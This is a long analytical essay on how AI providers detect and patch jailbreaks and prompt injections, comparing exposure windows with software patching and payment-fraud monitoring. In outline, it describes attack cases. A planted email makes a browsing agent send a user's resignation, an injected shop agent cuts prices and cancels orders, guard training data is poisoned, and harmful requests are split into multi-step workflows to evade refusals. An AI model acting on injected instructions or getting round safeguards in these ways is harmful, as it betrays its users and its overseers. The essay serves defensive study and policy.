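Once staff confirm a gap, language models write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. If the new harm is helping people gamble, the harmless half is also about gambling, so the guard can't just block the whole subject. The system then keeps every example the current guard classifies wrongly or with low confidence, along with some easier ones.

This selection matters because a guard can miss one kind of attack and flag too many harmless requests when screening for another. Sangfor's original guard caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests. It caught 97% of attacks disguised as role-play but also flagged 67% of the harmless requests. After the updates, it caught 99% of the gambling requests and 98% of the role-play attacks, with false positive rates below 2%. In two months, the system closed 14 of 15 gaps, typically taking about a day for each. The exception was an attack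 in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples.

Sangfor's system learns only from single requests or exchanges, which is its main limitation for agents. An agent may go wrong gradually over hundreds of steps, and nobody has yet shown that the system can learn from such sessions.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that updates itself when it detects unusual inputs. It typically needed only two update steps to reach its best performance against a new wave of jailbreaks. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on their three new kinds of harm, it never reacted to two of them because the requests looked normal, so its fast learning didn't help.

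### Looking up past attacks instead of retraining

Retraining costs money, can make a model lose some of what it learned earlier, and may need repeating for every model that a provider runs. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead keep a searchable collection of harmful requests outside the model, each paired with a safe response. When a new attack appears, the provider adds a few examples of it. For every incoming request, the system finds the most similar examples and shows them to the model before it answers.

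In a preliminary test on three small open models, a fixed set of examples reduced the average success rate of one new attack only from 53.4% to 40.6%. Showing the models four examples of that attack brought the rate below 10%. In two of three cases, once the collection contained 8 to 16 examples of an attack, the search found them nearly every time, even among 50,000 others.

A provider could add such examples much faster than it could train a new guard, and could use them for several models. Ming and colleagues object that memory-based defences can only store attacks someone has already encountered and work poorly against variants. Retrieval may therefore be most useful as a temporary measure while a provider trains and tests a better guard.

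Whichever method a provider uses, fixing some weaknesses requires redesigning the guard rather than just adding new examples. Cunningham and colleagues replaced their separate classifiers with the exchange classifier for this reason.

### OpenAI's loop for its browsing agent

Rapid response usually begins after an outsider has attacked, but OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attempt to find attacks before outsiders do. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a separate model to attack this agent, rewarding it for successful attacks. The attacking model tries a prompt injection on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the copy's private reasoning, and revises the attack. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, which should give OpenAI an advantage.

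When the attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and may also change the monitors and instructions around it. OpenAI can respond in the same way to attacks it sees in real traffic. In December 2025, the company gave all Atlas users an agent trained this way, but it didn't publish attack success rates from before and after the update.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a successor, an attacker that trains alongside a group of defending models so that each side has to improve as the other does. Against GPT-5.1, it found successful injections in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI used earlier versions of this attacker in training every main model since GPT-5.3. An early version discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked that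 Sol hadn't become safer merely by refusing more legitimate requests, and found no loss of ordinary abilities.

Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. But its training included attacks from GPT-Red, so this figure is a poor guide to how well it resists other attackers.

New attacks may also have less in common with old ones than a benchmark suggests. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real injections increasingly resemble the tricks people use on one another. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases won't help much against a plausible email from someone posing as a colleague. OpenAI expects prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be "fully 'solved'".

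### Noticing the attack in time

Peng and colleagues set out conditions under which rapid response would reduce misuse in the real world. The provider must find and fix a jailbreak before malicious users do much with it. That is more likely if most people who find jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods similar to those of attackers. It also helps if people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

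A monitor is much more likely to detect an attack that spreads widely. Suppose it detects one use in 20. On average, it will first detect a new jailbreak at the 20th use, even if 20 different people each use it once. A jailbreak posted on a public forum will soon reach that number. But if one attacker keeps it secret and uses it only three times, the monitor has a 14% chance of detecting it. At the same detection rate, a system that needs 30 real examples, as Sangfor's does for new kinds of harm, would need about 600 uses on average to collect them.

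Providers can also get examples without reading more customer traffic. Anthropic offers up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak and pays outside firms to search public forums and black markets. It thinks a weapon-builder is unlikely to find a highly effective jailbreak long before these other people do. This is reasonable for attackers of ordinary skill, but experts outside the bounty programme have found universal jailbreaks that Anthropic's paid testers missed. Monitoring real traffic remains useful for attacks that nobody reports, although Anthropic acknowledges that privacy and retention rules limit what its offline monitors can examine.

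### Which agent tasks can wait for a fix?

The other main condition is that each failure must be fairly harmless. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate if a single output can directly cause substantial harm. For a chatbot, the harm from one output depends on how much dangerous help it provides. For an agent, it also depends on what the agent has permission to do.

OpenAI's demonstration of an attack on Atlas shows how little time there may be to respond to an attack. A user asked the agent to write an out-of-office message. Because the attacker had planted an email in the inbox, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Improving the agent the following week could protect other users, but this user's resignation would already have been sent.

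By contrast, OpenAI could tolerate the damage from its attack on a vending machine in its own office. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red got the agent running the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The owner can keep such losses small by limiting the stock, and can then fix the agent.

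| Agent's task | Possible result of one failure | Can the provider rely on a later fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing public web pages | A misleading summary | Usually, if the user can check it before acting |
| Editing a separate copy of some code | A bad change | Usually, if people review changes and the agent has no access to passwords |
| Running a small shop | Some lost money or stock | Yes, if the owner caps the losses |
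| Reading private email and sending replies | A leak of confidential documents | No, because nobody can recall the information |
| Making payments or deleting files | A large or permanent loss | Only if something else stops the action first |

A provider can move some tasks into the safer group by making the agent ask for confirmation before a purchase or an important message. OpenAI puts its confirmation rules for ChatGPT in the instructions that the model reads, so it can change them quickly without retraining. Users can help by keeping the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need. But people may approve confirmation requests without reading them, and an agent that asks about everything isn't much use.

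A small loss can also become a large one across a fleet. If a malicious page makes one shopping agent overpay by $5, the failure hardly matters, but if it does the same to 200,000 agents before the fix reaches them, their owners lose $1 million. A provider therefore can't judge from one session whether a failure is low-stakes, because that depends on the total damage from every copy the attack could reach.

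### When attackers supply the training data

Attackers can corrupt a defence that learns from attacks, because they write some of its training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that planted examples making up about 1% of the training data could make an updated guard block harmless requests on a chosen subject or let harmful requests through.

One defence is to vet examples before using them. Huang and colleagues tested a language model as a screener, and it missed about 10% of the planted examples and wrongly rejected about 4% of the genuine ones. In another test, they replaced the model that writes the variants with one that its developers had made more resistant to manipulation, and the share of harmless legal questions that the guard blocked fell from 98% to zero. The researchers caution that their attacks were fixed, and that an attacker who adapted to either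 defence would probably do better.

Sangfor's staff confirm every new threat before the system trains on it. Confirming a threat and preparing the examples takes about two hours. Ming and colleagues say the company keeps this step partly because it makes the system hard to corrupt. A provider could also give more weight to examples from testers it knows, although it would then learn more slowly from attacks in ordinary traffic.

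Vetting will miss some planted examples, so the provider also has to test the updated guard on data it wasn't trained on. Sangfor's system accepts an update only if it scores high on the new threat and only slightly lower than before on any earlier one. The system also trains each version from the same original model, so staff can discard a bad update completely.

However, these tests can miss a narrow fault. Suppose an update makes the guard block every question about a subject that accounts for 0.01% of harmless traffic. A random test of 10,000 harmless conversations would contain about one such question, and the overall refusal rate would barely change. To find the fault, the provider would need separate tests for many subjects, including rare ones. It would also need fresh attacks to check whether the new guard now lets harmful requests through.

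A staged release offers another chance to catch mistakes, and the CrowdStrike outage showed what can happen without one. If the provider first gives the update to 1% of customers, a sudden rise in refusals or complaints should reveal a guard that blocks too much. Too much blocking is also less disruptive if customers have an alternative. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol with cyber safeguards that blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, it let ChatGPT and Codex users retry a request on a less capable model.

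Complaints won't reveal a guard that blocks too little, because an attacker who gets through has no reason to report it. To check for this, the provider could run the old and new guards side by side during the first stage and have people examine the requests that only the old one would have blocked. Some of these will be harmless requests that the old guard was wrong to block, but a cluster of harmful ones would be a good reason to stop the release.

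## How quickly discovered attacks are closed

A staged release makes an update safer but also slower, and attackers can use the delay. The exposure window has three parts: the time a provider takes to notice an attack, to build a fix, and to get the fix running everywhere. If attackers make a attempts a day and a share s of them succeed, then

expected successes = a · s · (t_notice + t_build + t_rollout)

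with the times in days. At 200 attempts a day and a 50% success rate, attackers get 300 successes in three days and about 12 in three hours.

The formula assumes a steady number of attempts, but a jailbreak that people share attracts more users each day. If attackers make ten attempts on the first day, the number doubles daily, and half succeed, there will be 35 successes in three days and 635 in seven. Most of the damage can therefore occur in the last few days of a window. During a gradual rollout, attacks do less harm than the rollout's length suggests, because part of the fleet already has the fix. If the update spreads evenly, about half of the attempts during the rollout will reach updated instances.

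The formula also counts every success equally, so it is a poor guide to harms that need only one.

### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Both went offline within four days because of a reported jailbreak. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The account of the calls and the time users lost access come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

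| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls US officials about a jailbreak of Fable. At least five other companies also call that evening or the next morning |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export control directive |
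| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos for a set of US organizations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
| 1 July | Fable returns on Anthropic's own platforms |

The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

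Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards. They had the model identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only that the model had identified minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Its 30 June post mentions the exploit code.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much this mattered. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders would ask. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have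 happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. The report isn't public, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

Anthropic also says that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for Fable, but that claim depends on what counts as universal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that according to Anthropic's own safety documentation, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days.

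Claims on social media are weaker evidence than Amazon's report. According to SecurityWeek, after one researcher posted examples of an apparent jailbreak, Anthropic replied that Fable hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

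As that review shows, a provider that knows about an attack can also search stored conversations for people who used it earlier and estimate the harm done before the fix. The 30-day retention that Anthropic requires for Fable is partly meant for this kind of work. The search can still miss uses that the provider doesn't recognize.

### What the Fable fix achieved

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. If attackers made 200 attempts a day with this technique, at most about two a day would now get through. Anthropic expects the answers to those to lack the detail an attacker would need. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks others.

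The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says the center's researchers judged both versions extraordinarily strong.

The fix made Fable worse at ordinary work. Anthropic says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but hasn't said by how much. Fable was already cautious at launch, when Anthropic's head of product management for research acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first. Early figures from Anthropic showed that under 5% of sessions fell back to Opus, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*. On a fleet that handles 10 million sessions a day, 5% would be 500,000. Opus presumably gave some of the affected users an adequate answer.

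Fable returned 20 days after Amazon's first call, but this isn't a good estimate of how long a classifier takes to build, because part of that time went on negotiation and approval. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic over several weeks to "analyze and approve" the model.

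The shutdown closed off the attack in about a day by removing the model instead of repairing it. It also cut off every other user from Fable for more than two weeks. In an open letter, 76 security chiefs, researchers and investors argued that this took the best tools away from defenders while other models offered the same capability, according to Patch Day Alert's *A model was pulled for being too good at finding bugs*. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who wanted that particular help could have got it from another model the same evening. A shutdown makes more sense when no other available model can do the same harm.

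### Prompt injection in agent products

Repairs to agents have often taken weeks or months. In January 2025, the security firm Aim reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. A malicious email could make Copilot leak private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft finished the repair in May, after a fix in April proved incomplete. It made the change on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything.

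A similar flaw affected the research agent in ChatGPT. Radware, another security firm, showed that a planted email could make the agent send information from a user's inbox to an attacker. OpenAI fixed this, but Radware then found another way to get data out and reported it that September.

| Product | Reported | Fixed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | About four months |
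| ChatGPT, first flaw | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About seven weeks |
| ChatGPT, second flaw | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days |
| Cursor | 7 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 22 days |

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows why the parts of the window should be measured separately. Its developers added a fix to their code one day after Aim's report, so faster engineering would have saved a day at most. But they didn't release the corrected version for another three weeks, and even then each user remained exposed until their copy was updated.

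All these times start when the flaw was reported. If an attacker had found one of the flaws earlier, the true exposure window would be longer. Fleet-wide monitoring could shorten that earlier period by revealing that many agents had started sending data to the same unfamiliar address, but it can't do much about the slow release of a fix.

### Jailbreaks that several providers share

David Kuszmar discovered a jailbreak called Inception that worked with nearly the same wording on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other services. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software companies handle security flaws, notified most of the providers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) was published on 25 April, so most providers had 50 days to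 respond before publication and X had 17.

The notice says various providers had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But six of the seven companies it lists, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave no statement. The centre marks their status as "Unknown", so users could not tell from the notice which services were safe.

*How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, July 2026) described several such bypasses that worked on nearly all the major models. On 5 December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that one of them, Inception, still worked on Claude with exactly the same prompts. According to this account, the researcher retried it after Anthropic had marked two reported jailbreaks as resolved. The researcher also says Anthropic didn't answer follow-up messages.

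This is one person's claim, and it doesn't establish that the jailbreak kept working throughout the 21 months since the first notice. Anthropic may have fixed the models it offered in 2025 and then released a new one with the same weakness. A provider can guard against this by keeping a record of every known attack and testing each new model against all of them before release. If the claim is right, Anthropic either skipped this test for Inception or ran it and accepted the result, perhaps because it judged the answers harmless. The CERT centre had rated the jailbreak, on its own, as low severity.

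### Reports that don't reach anyone

A provider can't close an attack it doesn't know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that outside researchers often have no safe way to report one. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

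OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Two of those three make the models that were cheapest to break in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which came from Gleave's organization, FAR.AI. A company that neglects one kind of protection may neglect others too, so this doesn't prove that a reporting channel would have made the models safer.

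Google argues that such programmes are the wrong tool because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, as Peng and colleagues found in their rapid response experiments. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons that Google offers instead of such a programme, they received no acknowledgement and had no way to describe how a jailbreak worked.

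Even the better programmes can delay fixes at other companies. For biological, chemical and nuclear risks, OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements that cover everything they submit. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may be unable to warn the other companies. One company could close the attack in a day while its competitors remained exposed for months.

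Confidentiality has a purpose, because anyone who reads about a working jailbreak before it is fixed can use it. In ordinary security research, researchers handle this with an embargo, a limited period in which they tell only the affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same for AI, with an independent clearinghouse that would notify every affected company at once and later publish how long each took to respond. They write that the public and policymakers currently can't see how quickly companies respond. The cases with known dates therefore aren't enough to estimate a typical repair time, particularly since researchers may be more inclined to publicize the slow ones.

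After the Fable shutdown, Anthropic improved its own reporting channel so that anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can tell other affected companies about it. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, so a researcher who wants money still has a reason to sell the jailbreak to someone else. The company is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

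### Deciding what to fix first

Once a report arrives, someone has to decide how urgent it is. Anthropic and its partners proposed scoring each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what attackers can already do with other tools?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can people find it?

Amazon's technique shows how these scores can conflict. According to Anthropic, it added almost nothing to existing tools and worked only for a narrow task, which would make it a low priority. But the prompts were simple, so it might score high for ease of use. Two companies could agree on all four scores and still disagree about how urgently to respond.

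The developer also has an incentive to choose a low score, because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. CNAS therefore recommends that US agencies run a permanent process to receive reports, reproduce the attack and its variants, test them on other companies' models, and assess the risk. Such a process might have shown within a day or two whether Haiku 4.5 could do what Fable had done. It would also need weekend staff to avoid adding delay.

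### Narrow patches and broad ones

A fix can be quick because it blocks only the reported version of an attack. Other versions may still work, as with the second ChatGPT flaw, so a narrow patch lowers s in the formula without bringing it to zero. Suppose a patch cuts the success rate from 50% to 3.2%, the rate in the earlier example for an unseen version of a known attack. At 200 attempts a day, attackers would still succeed 6.4 times a day on average. After 47 days, they would have another 300 successes, as many as in the original three-day window. A provider that counted the case as closed on the day of the patch would by then have missed half of the harm.

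Attackers can also change the structure of a task instead of its wording. According to CybersecAsia, researchers led by the Alan Turing Institute found that a coding assistant refused the vast majority of direct malicious requests but complied with all of them when they were spread over a multi-step workflow. A patch trained on single requests would probably not help against this kind of attack.

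The same article describes an argument by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every attack by someone who adapts to it. Vassilev concludes that providers need to keep testing and updating. His argument doesn't establish how long an attacker will need to find the next gap. That time is more useful for assessing an exposure window, because a guard that fails once a year is much better than one that fails weekly.

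A broader patch catches more variants but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's cyber classifier from the start to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that slipped slightly past the boundary would usually reach only harmless material. Moussouris, quoted by Willison (2026), objected that Amazon's prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the capability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. The July classifier's extra false alarms are consistent with that warning.

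For a severe attack, a provider could temporarily accept more wrongly stopped sessions by putting a crude, broad block in place within hours, then replacing it with a better-trained guard after a few days. If the crude block wrongly stopped an extra 0.1% of sessions on a fleet handling 10 million a day, it would interrupt 10,000 people's work daily. That might be reasonable for three days against an attack on a power grid, but not for three months against a jailbreak that makes a model swear. Anthropic similarly plans to take preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

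### Ordinary software

Ordinary software has the same three-part window, but the rollout is usually much slower because each organization has to install the fix. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to figures compiled by Patch Day Alert, a newsletter on software updates, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on that list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fix one was 43 days.

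The security firm Mandiant estimates that when attackers exploit a software flaw, the first attack comes on average seven days before the patch. Most flaws are never exploited. Of 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025, 357 (0.7%) were both remotely exploitable and in active use by attackers. CISA now gives civilian federal agencies three days to fix the highest-risk flaws.

The 43 days are the time organizations took to fix their own systems, while the 20 days for Fable and the 22 for Cursor run from a researcher's report to the company's release, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Any delay by users in installing the release would add to Cursor's time but not to Fable's, because Fable is a hosted model.

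A hosted provider can also update a guard on its own servers without publishing the change. This helps because a software patch can reveal the flaw it repairs. Attackers can compare the old and new code, and AI models have made this comparison much faster. Attackers can still probe the new guard, but they risk detection when they do.

### Hosted and downloaded models

A provider can fix a hosted model centrally, but not always in one step. Fable also runs on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and when Anthropic restored the model on its own platforms, it promised only to re-enable it on the others as quickly as possible. A provider with several partners has to check that a fix has reached all of them before it can consider the attack closed.

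A developer that lets people download a model loses this control. It can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it or delete the old one. Users can also remove the safeguards altogether. In *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (The New York Times, 2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says that removing them was very complicated a year earlier but that people can now do it from a phone.

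A company that hosts an open model for customers on its own servers is an intermediate case. It can add a guard and update it centrally, but nobody can stop a customer from downloading the same model and running it without one. For copies on private machines, the rollout time in the formula has no upper limit, and the developer's last reliable chance to prevent misuse is before it releases the weights.

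## What fraud detection teaches

Payment cards have had both kinds of defence for decades, and the industry publishes how much criminals still steal. The chip in a card corresponds to per-instance robustness. It generates a new code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless, whereas a magnetic stripe gives out the same data every time. Fleet-wide monitoring corresponds to the scoring systems that banks and networks such as Visa use to compare each payment with patterns across all the cards they handle.

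### How a bank scores a payment

When someone pays, the shop sends the bank a short message with the card number, amount, time and merchant. The scoring system turns this into *features*, numbers that help separate fraud from honest spending. Many features compare the payment with a *behaviour profile*, a compact summary of how the cardholder normally spends. The system can update a profile without rereading the card's history, for example by keeping a running average:

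m_new = (1 − λ)·m_old + λ·x

Here x is the latest amount and λ sets how quickly old purchases lose weight in the average. If the average is £30 and λ is 0.1, a £500 purchase is about 17 times the average and raises it to £77.

Other features depend on other people's cards. Suppose 40 people buy petrol at one station, and criminals later use 12 of their cards elsewhere. No single card's history would point to the station, but the 12 histories together suggest that someone copied cards there, so the bank can watch the other 28 cards more closely.

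A model trained on past payments, each labelled honest or fraudulent, combines the features into a score. Visa said in 2019 that its system weighed about 500 features in roughly a millisecond. The bank then approves the payment, declines it or asks the customer to confirm it.

The threshold for declining depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss if a fraud goes through, and C the cost of turning away an honest customer. Declining is cheaper when

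p·L > (1 − p)·C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, the average fraud on a remote purchase (one made online, by phone or by post) was £132 in 2025. If turning away an honest customer costs the bank £5, it should decline a payment of that size once the probability of fraud passes 3.6%. At that threshold, it turns away about 26 honest customers for each fraud it stops. For a £2,000 payment, the threshold falls to 0.25%, or 400 honest customers per fraud. Asking for confirmation costs less than refusing, so a bank can do it at much lower probabilities of fraud.

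When cardholders report payments they didn't make, the bank labels those payments as fraud and retrains the model. These labels may arrive weeks late, and a declined payment gets no label unless the customer says whether it was genuine.

### What happened when chips arrived

US card networks changed their liability rules in October 2015. If a customer presented a chip card and the shop had no chip terminal, the shop now had to pay for counterfeit fraud instead of the bank. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, report the Federal Reserve's figures for the first full year:

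| US card payments | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person spending authenticated by chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Fraud per $100 spent | 13.55 cents | 13.46 cents |

In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion, but remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, and the overall fraud rate hardly changed. The obvious explanation is that criminals who could no longer copy cards began using stolen numbers online.

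Longer records complicate the American case. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that remote debit card fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard rose faster in the two years before the change than in the two years after it. The rate had already climbed from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015. In many other countries, remote fraud did rise sharply right after they introduced chips. The bank suggests that American criminals had less reason to move to remote fraud, partly because in-person fraud remained fairly easy.

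Cards kept their magnetic stripes, and terminals could fall back on them when a chip failed. An earlier Kansas City Fed briefing shows that counterfeit debit fraud on the same networks fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then returned to 9.1 by 2021. In Australia and France, the 2021 rate for credit and debit cards together was around 0.1 cents. A strong defence achieves much less if attackers can still choose the old one. AI providers face the same problem when they keep older models available. Zhipu, for example, turned to an older Claude model when the newer one's safeguards hindered it.

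European law has since begun requiring a second proof of identity, such as a one-time passcode, for many payments. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the EU's banking regulator and central bank, found that card fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area than for domestic payments. The rule may not apply to those foreign payments, but they differ in other ways too, so it probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The EBA (2025) also warns that criminals now target exempt payments or trick customers into approving fraudulent ones.

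In Britain, losses from payments that criminals tricked customers into authorizing rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, while losses from unauthorized payments fell by 5% to £703.4 million. A passcode doesn't stop a payment the customer wants to make, and monitoring has trouble too. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small payments that look normal. Romance scams involve 9.7 payments on average. A hijacked AI agent is similarly hard to stop because it acts with its owner's real permissions.

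### Losses, prevented fraud and wrongly declined payments

Britain's records for cards alone show what a decade of work on both layers has achieved:

| UK-issued cards | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit fraud | £36.9 million | £4.7 million |
| Lost and stolen cards | £96.3 million | £109.8 million |
| Remote purchases | £432.3 million | £423.5 million |
| All card fraud, including other types | £618.1 million | £594.9 million |
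| Confirmed cases | 1.82 million | 3.78 million |
| Fraud prevented | £986.0 million | £1,333.3 million |
| Losses per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |

Counterfeit fraud has fallen by 87%, but total losses have fallen by only 4%. Criminals now commit fraud on twice as many cards but steal slightly less in total. As a share of spending, losses have fallen by about a third, which is the fairer measure because people now use their cards more. Banks stopped about 69% of attempted card fraud by value in 2025. The 69% figure is less certain than the loss figures because banks have to judge whether the payments they stopped were fraudulent.

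Results elsewhere have been better or worse. Fraud on cards issued in the EEA came to €1.3 billion in 2024, or 3.3 cents per €100. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* reports that debit card fraud at larger banks rose from 7.8 cents per $100 in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023. Monitoring every payment therefore doesn't guarantee that fraud will fall.

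Official statistics rarely cover the honest payments that banks decline by mistake. The Federal Reserve survey that Gerdes and colleagues describe counts only frauds that went through. The best-known estimate dates from 2015, when the research firm Javelin put wrongly declined payments in the United States at $118 billion a year, about 13 times the losses from card fraud. Many of those customers presumably paid another way, so shops lost less than that. British fraud losses of 5.7p per £100 imply total card spending of about £1 trillion in 2025. If banks had wrongly declined even 0.5% of that, they would have blocked £5.2 billion in payments, nearly nine times the fraud losses.

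### Fake accounts that act together

Social networks face a problem closer to that of AI providers, because one attacker may control thousands of accounts, each of which may look genuine by itself. LinkedIn therefore groups accounts that share characteristics and judges each group as a whole, according to *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (@Scale, 2016), a summary of a LinkedIn talk.

Facebook's SynchroTrap looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at about the same time. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) explains that attackers' accounts behave this way because attackers run many accounts from a limited number of machines, and their customers want a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline.

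SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and an object, such as the page the account liked or the internet address it used. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set period, for example an hour. The similarity of accounts i and j over a week is

similarity = matched actions / (actions by i + actions by j − matched actions)

If one account takes ten actions, another takes eight, and six actions match, their similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5. The system links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold, then treats each set of connected accounts as a group. Facebook discarded small groups because it had found that almost all the accounts in groups of more than 200 were malicious.

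Comparing all of Facebook's 600 million daily users with each other would have required about 180 quadrillion comparisons. SynchroTrap compares only accounts that share an object, so a cluster of 200 machines could process a day's data in a few hours. The weekly analysis took about 15 more hours. SynchroTrap therefore finds campaigns after they have started.

In August 2013, the system found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples of the flagged accounts and confirmed that at least 99% were malicious in each of the five monitored activities. In the three activities where Facebook had other detection systems for comparison, those systems had missed 87% of the flagged accounts. The study doesn't report recall because nobody knew how many malicious accounts existed.

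If the samples were representative, SynchroTrap wrongly flagged about 9,000 accounts that month, or roughly 0.0015% of Facebook's daily users. The stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues tested on AI agents stopped 1.47% of harmless conversations in its harder test. The two rates count different things, but a thousandfold gap still matters. SynchroTrap can be so strict about what it flags because it looks only for large groups of accounts that keep acting together. An AI misuse campaign of 50 sessions would fall well below its 200-account cut-off.

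Among the Facebook accounts reviewed for installing malicious apps, attackers had taken about 64% from real users through malware or deception. Facebook gave suspicious accounts a test to prove that a person was in control and cancelled the actions that matched the campaign, rather than simply banning every account it flagged. Some attackers passed the test, and Facebook caught between 5% and 15% of the accounts twice.

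An attacker could also spread actions out to avoid matches. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how many accounts can act on one object without detection, but for a week divided into hours, their formula gives about 10^49 accounts, far more than any attacker could use. In practice, the protection is that attackers need more time and machines to spread their actions out.

AI providers can use the same signals for some problems. For example, synchronized traffic helped Anthropic identify DeepSeek's accounts. But fake followers must all follow the same person, while the parts of a distributed AI task may share no visible target.

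### Where the comparison breaks down

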